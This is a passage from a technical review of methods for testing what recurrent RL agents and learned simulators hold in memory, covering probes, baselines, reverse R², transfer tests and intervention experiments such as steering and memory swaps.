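The evidence that the memory supports inference about unvisited places is weaker. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues take this to show that the memory includes expectations about unexplored space, which let the second agent, for example, cut across a room instead of following two walls. But 0.32 metres is little more than one step, and they don't report this distance for second agents with an empty memory, which would also stray from the first agent's path.

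The experiment avoids one problem with decoders, because nobody trains the second agent on labelled maps. But the second agent is a large recurrent network with its own training, so it can do inference just as a flexible probe can. If the transplanted memory held only a list of positions, the second agent might learn to find shortcuts in that list. A further control would give the second agent the first one's full path as raw positions. If it did as well as the agents with the transplanted memory, the experiment would not have shown that the memory is more useful than a record of the trip.

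In a related test, the researchers removed the second agent's position and heading readings, leaving it only the transplanted memory and its own last action. It still often completed trips of up to 5 metres. The return trip was easier, partly because the agent starts facing away from its goal and can make progress by turning around. Success over short distances is some evidence that the memory holds usable spatial information, though simple rules can explain part of the success.

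### Agents with a camera

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map test on agents with a depth camera, and the result was inconclusive. By overlap, the untrained memory did slightly better than the trained one. By *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on open cells and on blocked cells, the trained memory did better:

| Score | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true map | 42.9% | 40.1% |
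| Balanced accuracy | 53.1% | 61.8% |

A constant guess gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the decoder on the untrained memory had learned very little about where the walls were. It still reached an overlap of 42.9%, higher than the 32.5% of the trained blind agent. The two overlaps aren't directly comparable because the houses were different, but the result shows that an overlap score means little without a baseline. Balanced accuracy is more informative here, and it was almost 9 points higher for the trained memory.

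The memory transplant couldn't settle the question because agents with a camera already take nearly the shortest route, which leaves a second agent no room to improve. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and that the camera provides one. They add that a sighted agent might store a sparser representation, such as a network of connected places, and rely on vision for the rest. Either way, the study's main claim about maps holds only for agents without vision.

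### Variables that do not affect the reward

Lambrechts and colleagues asked whether training increases information about hidden variables in general or only about those that matter for reward. They trained five types of recurrent network, each with two layers of 32 units, to estimate the future reward of each action. Periodically during training, they estimated the mutual information between memory and belief.

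The estimate comes from a separate neural network T, which receives a memory m and a belief b. Some pairs come from the same moment, and others combine a memory with a belief from a different moment. Any function T gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(m; b) ≥ average of T over true pairs − log(average of exp(T) over shuffled pairs)

Training T to separate true pairs from shuffled ones raises this limit. T had two hidden layers of 256 units and was trained on 10,000 pairs, so it is comparable to an MLP probe. The published procedure calculates the final estimate from the same pairs used to train T, so the estimate may be too high if T has memorised them.

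Across all the network types, the linear correlation between this information and reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 in the five environments (three T-Mazes and two mountain hikes with the simulated hiker), and the rank correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. In the T-Maze with a corridor of length 100, the best networks reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

The first measurement in each curve is an untrained baseline, but the histories also change during training because the agent's behaviour does. The test with a fully random policy removes this problem by giving the network the same kind of histories at every stage, but the researchers ran it only on the GRU.

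A correlation between reward and information can also arise because training makes the memory retain everything for longer. The *irrelevant-variable control* addresses this by adding variables that do not affect the reward. Each variable's starting value, its change at every step and the noise in the agent's observation of it are random, each with a variance of 1. The researchers measured the information about the relevant and irrelevant variables separately. If training only made the memory retain more, information about both should rise.

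In both the T-Maze with a corridor of length 50 and the mountain hike, the GRU's information about the relevant variables rose during training and its information about the irrelevant ones fell, whether there was one irrelevant variable or four. *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, a poster on the same work by Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, shows the curves over 5,000 episodes in the maze and 10,000 on the mountain. The changes continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

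Most of the other network types showed the same pattern. The exception was the bistable recurrent cell (BRC), which is designed to hold information for a long time. In the T-Maze with four irrelevant variables, its information about the relevant ones did not increase, and it never earned a high reward. Even with only one irrelevant variable, its information about that variable did not fall. The network that failed to learn the task also failed to filter its inputs, which supports the idea that the filtering comes from learning the task.

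### How well the irrelevant variables match the relevant ones

Because the irrelevant variables have more entropy, the absolute numbers of bits are not comparable, and only the direction of change is informative.

The two kinds of variable also make very different demands on memory. The belief about one irrelevant variable is a bell curve around a best estimate μ. Its variance P soon settles at the value that one more step leaves unchanged:

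P = (P + 1) / (P + 2), which gives P ≈ 0.62

The same number is the weight on the newest observation, so the estimate is a leaky average:

μ_t = 0.38 · μ_{t−1} + 0.62 · o_t

The last three observations account for 94% of the information about the irrelevant variables. A random network with a fading memory retains recent observations well, so it starts with much of this information. Encoding the maze layout requires a memory of 50 steps or more, so a random network starts with little information about it. The curve for the irrelevant variables therefore starts high and the curve for the layout starts low, which leaves room for them to move towards each other.

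The irrelevant curve could also fall if every unit's memory became longer, because the network might then share less information with the irrelevant belief without having learned which variable matters. For example, a unit that averages observations by keeping 90% of its old value at each step mixes in too many old ones. It estimates the irrelevant variable with a squared error of 4.3, compared with 0.62 for the exact belief. A network with many different units could partly compensate, so it is hard to say how large this effect is.

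A closer control would add a second cue at the start of the maze that is as easy to see as the real one but unrelated to the treasure. Remembering either cue would take the same 50 steps of memory. If training increased the information about the real cue but not the other, a longer memory could not explain the difference. Lambrechts and colleagues' experiment does rule out the possibility that the network stores more of everything it observes.

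### What newer work adds

More recent studies have tested a wider range of networks and included some of the missing comparisons. In 2025, *Echo of Bayes* reported that probes on trained recurrent networks could reconstruct beliefs that closely matched the exact ones in two environments. As in the three older studies, the researchers knew the true state but the agent did not. A close match shows that the belief is recoverable, but it doesn't show whether the network learned to compute it, whether the network only retained past inputs, or whether the probe did the inference.

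*Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models*, also from 2025, reports that purely linear networks predicted almost optimally. An agent can therefore be nearly optimal and still show no advantage over a linear probe on the full history.

Other recent studies have used closer baselines. Bush and colleagues (2025) used the current observation, Leeftink and colleagues (2026) used the true state, and Jerpelea (2026) used a model trained on a closely related process.

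The table lists which controls the three older studies ran.

| Control | Hennig and colleagues | Wijmans and colleagues | Lambrechts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Yes, with several sizes and gains | Yes for maps and the memory transplant, no for collisions | Only as the start of the training curves |
| Same histories for trained and untrained networks | Yes | Yes | Only with a fully random policy, for the GRU |
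| Raw history | No | No | No |
| Control task with random labels | No | No | No |
| Type of decoder | Linear | Linear for collisions, multilayer for maps and positions | Multilayer |
| Ceiling from the exact belief | Yes | No | Yes, in the T-Maze without random moves |
| Memory paired with the wrong run | No | Yes, for past and future positions | Yes, as part of the estimator |
| Another task or variable | Settling times in Task 1 and Task 2 | No | Irrelevant variables |
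| Effect of the memory on behaviour | No | Yes, memory transplant | No |

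## Tests that decoding cannot replace: geometry, transfer and intervention

In long episodes, the parity unit of Task B passes all the earlier tests. Those tests don't show whether the door is a main part of the agent's memory or whether the agent acts on the unit. In a 256-unit memory, the other 255 units may carry something else. If the layer that chooses actions gives the parity unit a weight of zero, the agent would behave the same without it.

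### How much of the memory the variable accounts for

Kutluozen and colleagues, who proved how easily random features make a variable decodable, recommend also fitting a linear map in the opposite direction from an ordinary probe, from the variable to the whole memory vector. The *reverse R²* is the share of the memory's variance that this map explains:

reverse R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

Here m is the memory, m̂ is its best linear prediction from the hidden variable, and m̄ is its average. Three memories from Task B show how much it can differ when the ordinary score doesn't:

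| Memory in Task B | R² of the probe | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Parity unit alone | 1 | 1 |
| Parity unit and three leaky sums | 1 | 0.17 |
| Untrained tanh unit and three leaky sums | 1 | 0.01 |

Kutluozen and colleagues found a similar spread in their simulation, using networks 1,024 units wide. The reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay, 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for one with random weights. The ordinary R² was close to 1 for all three. They suspect that weight decay helps because a network needs large weights to read a quantity from a direction in which activity barely varies, so penalising large weights makes the quantity account for more of the variation in activity. But they trained their networks to output the two quantities, and an agent that learns from reward isn't trained to output the hidden variable. A low reverse R² would therefore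 be unsurprising even in an agent that tracks the variable well.

A variable that consists of one number can explain variance along only one direction of the memory, so its reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the top principal component, the direction in which the memory varies most. For a variable with r independent numbers, the maximum is the share in the top r components. With the parity unit and the leaky sums, the maximum for the door is 0.79, and its reverse R² is about a fifth of that.

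*Spectral concentration* tests whether the variable lies in those leading directions. The researcher keeps only the top r principal components, rescales them to equal variance, and calculates the reverse R² on the result. This score is 0 for the memory in the second row of the table, because the top component consists entirely of leaky sums. In the simulation, the score was close to 1 for both trained networks at every width, but for random networks it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, so the test distinguishes training from random features less clearly in wide networks.

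Both numbers still need to be compared with an untrained baseline. In Task A, the untrained leaky sums have a reverse R² of about 0.95 for the log-odds, because all three units roughly follow the running total. Kutluozen and colleagues also found a higher reverse R² in random vision models than in trained ones on two of their image sets, dSprites and MPI3D, even though the image features could be decoded more accurately from the trained models. The random models' activations varied along only a few directions, so a few features could account for much of the variance.

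Both measures are linear, so if a memory encodes an agent's location on a ring as a point on a circle, the position number explains little of the memory's variance, even though the code is perfect. Giving each location its own 0-or-1 entry solves this for a variable with few values. In two of six comparisons between trained and random vision models, the way the researchers coded the features determined which model won.

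The more serious problem with reverse R² is that a signal with little variance can still drive behaviour. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the direction that Llama-2-7B, a language model, uses to represent a person's birth year. Changing the activations along one direction shifted the decade that the model predicted, although the variance along this direction was 3.8, compared with 25,570 for the top principal component. A low reverse R² therefore doesn't show that a variable is unused by an agent.

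### Whether the probe works under new conditions

In a transfer test, the researcher trains a probe under one set of conditions and scores it under another without retraining. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same layouts of people and animals in two visual styles, trained probes for position on one style and tested them on the other. For the vision model DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For the same model with random weights, it was 0.51 within a style and 0.23 across styles, so the gap between the trained and untrained models was about 0.4 in both cases. Kutluozen and colleagues used correlations because activations had a different scale in each style, which pushed the uncorrected R² as low as −58.8.

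In Task B, a linear probe trained after three observations reads the door's state perfectly from the leaky sums and the untrained tanh unit. After a fourth observation, the same probe is right exactly half the time. Reversing all four observations reverses the sign of all these units, and so of the prediction, but leaves the door's state unchanged because the four sign changes cancel. Retraining the probe wouldn't help, because its best R² would be 0. A probe on the parity unit is right after both 4 and 40 observations.

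To test transfer in agents, the researcher can lengthen the corridor, replace the trained policy with a partly random one, or train the probe on early steps and test it on late ones. A probe can fail to transfer even when the agent remembers the cue, because the memory may encode the cue differently at step 5 and at step 45, and the agent may read both codes correctly. Successful transfer may not show that training produced the encoding, either. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, where the probe had to extrapolate to more extreme values, random networks nearly caught up with trained ones at large widths.

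### Changing the memory and watching the agent

Only an intervention can show that the agent acts on the variable. For a linear probe with weights w, the smallest edit that moves the probe's output by δ is

m′ = m + δ · w / ‖w‖²

The researcher edits the memory in the middle of an episode and lets the agent continue. If the memory encodes a belief, the theory predicts how large an edit is needed to change the agent's choice. Suppose an agent has seen three cues, each correct with probability 0.8, and two pointed up. Its log-odds for "up" are 1.386. An edit that lowers them by 2.773 should reduce its belief in "up" from 0.8 to 0.2, and the agent should turn down at the crossroads. The choice should switch when the edit lowers the log-odds by 1.386, or by 4.159 if all three cues pointed up. The agent should also keep walking along the corridor normally, since an edit that makes it bump into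 walls has damaged more than the belief.

Any sufficiently large disturbance can change an agent's behaviour, so the edit needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, as in the Sokoban study. One random direction is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered language models towards particular kinds of event in the stories they wrote, a random direction lowered the rate of the targeted event by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that. The probe's direction had a much larger effect, raising the rate at the lower strength by 23.7 points relative to the random direction.

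*Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of robot-control models that work from images and instructions, has a more careful design. It compares the probe's direction with twenty random ones of equal length. A direction no better than random would have the largest effect of the 21 about once in 21 tries. The study also steers along the direction that encodes where the target lies, to confirm that an edit at that point in the model can change the robot's turn at all, and reruns the model unedited to check that it reproduces the recorded decisions.

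### Two studies of learned simulators

Two studies from 2026 edited learned simulators, which are networks trained to predict what an environment will show next. Neither network was a recurrent agent, but the same methods can be applied to one.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS, a transformer-based simulator, recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and the paddle's position almost perfectly. For the paddle and the score, a probe on the raw pixels did as well. For the ball, the pixel probe scored −1.31 and a probe on a random network −1.21. Scores this far below 0 suggest that the baseline probes overfitted, so it is hard to tell how much better the trained simulator is.

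Zhang then shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along each probe's direction and used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities moved. The size of the shift and the KL divergence had a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations. The correlation is weak evidence for this because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small edit in any direction that affects the prediction, and evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own squares. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. KL divergence also measures only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit had put it.

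Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, could check this, because they had exact simulators of both their environments. One was the board game Othello, in which a player encloses the opponent's tokens to flip their colour. The other, Rayworld, contains two moving discs that the network sees only as a row of brightness values along a fan of rays. They trained transformers to predict the next move or frame. Then they changed one thing in the exact simulator, flipping a token or moving a disc, edited the network's activations to match, and compared its next prediction with the simulator's. Their *edit index* is

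(distance to the unedited outcome − distance to the edited outcome) / (sum of the two distances)

This score covers only the parts of the output that the edit should change, and runs from −1 (the edit has no effect on the prediction) to +1 (the prediction matches the edited world). A separate score covers the rest of the output.

They compared two ways of editing. *Steering* moves the activations along the linear probe's directions. An *inverse map* is a second network, trained to predict the activations from the simulator's state, whose output replaces the activations in one layer. The table also gives the scores of linear probes on the raw history and on the trained network, where 0 is a constant guess and 1 is perfect:

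| Environment | Probe on history | Probe on network | Edit index, steering | Edit index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, looser placement rule | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, looser rule, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

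In Othello, probes decoded a token's colour almost perfectly in exactly the versions where editing the colour failed. When nothing flips and the usual placement rule applies, each cell always ends up with the same colour. A probe can then infer the colour from the cell, and the network need not represent colour separately. The raw-history baseline matched the network in both versions without flipping, which would have alerted a researcher to the problem.

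The raw-history baseline would not have revealed the problem in Rayworld, where the network beat it by a wide margin yet steering failed. After the edit, the probe decoded exactly the new disc positions from the activations, but the predicted frame hardly changed. The untrained baseline was more useful for detecting the problem, because a multilayer probe did nearly as well on a random network (0.945) as on the trained one (0.973).

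The inverse map worked in Rayworld, but this doesn't show that the network represents disc positions. By the middle layers, the network had already computed a rough version of the next frame, and Brodjian and colleagues think the inverse map wrote an approximation of that version. They argue that a network keeps only the distinctions its predictions need. To test this, they trained a network on a version of Rayworld with eight rays, in which the viewpoint changed from frame to frame and the network had to fix its internal state before it received the next viewpoint. The edit index for steering rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

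### Why a failed edit is ambiguous

If steering along a probe's direction fails, the agent may not use the variable, or it may read it along a different direction. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports an F1 score of 0.903 for decoding which corridor an agent's partner was heading for. But adding the probe's weights to the agent's memory didn't change its longer-term behaviour, and only one of the probe's three directions had more effect than a random direction.

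Emneby and colleagues explain one way this happens. Consider a probe that predicts a number, and take the memory's principal components one at a time. The weight that the probe gives to a component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the component + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and n is the number of samples. Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001. Without weight decay, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe's direction points almost entirely along a component that barely varies and that the network may never use. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.001.

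Emneby and colleagues tested this on the transformer in which Shai and colleagues had found the fractal of beliefs. When decoding the belief, the plain linear probe had about one-fortieth the squared error of the probe whose weight decay was best for steering. But steering along the plain probe's directions barely changed the network's predictions, and the error after steering was about 110 times that of the other probe. Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem, because the plain probe decoded better there too. The earlier advice to choose the weight decay by validation accuracy is therefore right for decoding but can be wrong for interventions. Emneby and colleagues choose it by the effect of the edits. They scored the winning probe on the same data, so a researcher who copies the method should choose the weight decay on some episodes and report results on others.

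A probe's weights can also include corrections for noise, as Mehrafarin and Konstas point out. Suppose one unit holds the variable plus some noise, and a second unit holds only the noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so an edit along its weights changes the two units in opposite directions. But the memories for two values of the variable differ, on average, only in the first unit. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore steer with differences between average activations instead of probe weights. In the T-Maze, the steering direction is the average memory when the treasure is up minus the average memory when it is down.

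The layer and time step of an edit also matter. In standard Othello, both steering and the inverse map worked best around the middle layers and failed in later ones. In the version with looser placement and no flipping, an inverse map trained on all steps reached an edit index of −0.03, but one trained only on the step of the edit reached +0.86. In a recurrent agent, the next memory update can undo the edit, especially if the researcher edits only one of an LSTM's two vectors.

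A useful check is to replace the agent's whole memory with its memory from the same step of another episode, where the treasure was on the other side. If the agent still turns as before, nothing in the memory at that step controls the turn. If it turns the other way, but changing the memory along the probe's direction has no effect, the probe has probably found the wrong direction.

### Why a successful edit can mislead

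An edit can also work for the wrong reason, because the edited memory may be one the agent never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural memories fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a memory at the right-hand edge with the second coordinate of a memory at the top edge gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate is natural. They found such departures with several common intervention methods. A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can activate connections that are inactive in normal use and still produce the expected behaviour.

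In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every unedited test prompt in four language models, then checked which successful edits depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when they trained the direction of the edit to produce the desired answer, 81% to 100% of the successes came mainly through planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range. The distance from an edited activation to the nearest natural one identified these false successes worse than chance on that task.

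The problem seems much rarer in models without planted pathways. In the GPT-2 and Pythia language models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, when the researchers had barred the edits from the directions that the model normally uses. Pathways whose units stay within their normal ranges are harder to detect, so even the low figures do not prove that the edits worked through the natural mechanism. The risk is greatest when researchers optimise the edit for the outcome they hope to see. A probe trained only to decode is less likely to find such pathways.

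Copying values from real episodes reduces the risk. For a direction v of length 1, Emneby and colleagues use

m′ = m + (v · m_source − v · m) · v

so the edited memory has the value along v that another example really produced. The combination of this value with the rest of the memory may still be unnatural, as with the disc. Replacing the whole memory avoids that, but can't show which part of it mattered, a limit that also applies to the memory transplant between blind agents.

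*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses both approaches. Its agents usually took around 250 steps to settle into stable behaviour. Starting them with a memory from an agent that had already settled cut this to around 50. Randomising only the components of that memory most closely linked to behaviour brought the time back to about 250. This supports the claim that those components matter, though randomising them may also have produced memories that disrupt the agent in other ways.

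### Which test to run first

The table orders the tests roughly by cost. The claim in the last column assumes that the agent passes and that the controls fail.

| Test | What it takes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse R² and spectral concentration | One more regression on the recorded memories | The variable is a main part of the memory |
| Transfer | New recordings from the same agent | The same readout works beyond the conditions of its training |
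| Swapping whole memories between episodes | Rerunning the agent from swapped memories | The agent acts on something in its memory |
| Editing along the probe's direction | Many reruns, with several directions, sizes and steps | The agent acts on the variable, and the probe has found a direction it uses |
| Inverse map, or a direction optimised for behaviour | Training another model, then rerunning the agent | The variable can be set from outside, possibly by a route the agent doesn't normally use |

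An agent can depend heavily on a direction with little variance, so the easier tests don't show whether to run the harder ones. A researcher who only wants to know whether the agent uses a variable can skip the first two rows and start by swapping memories. If the swap changes nothing at any step, there is no reason to search for a better direction.
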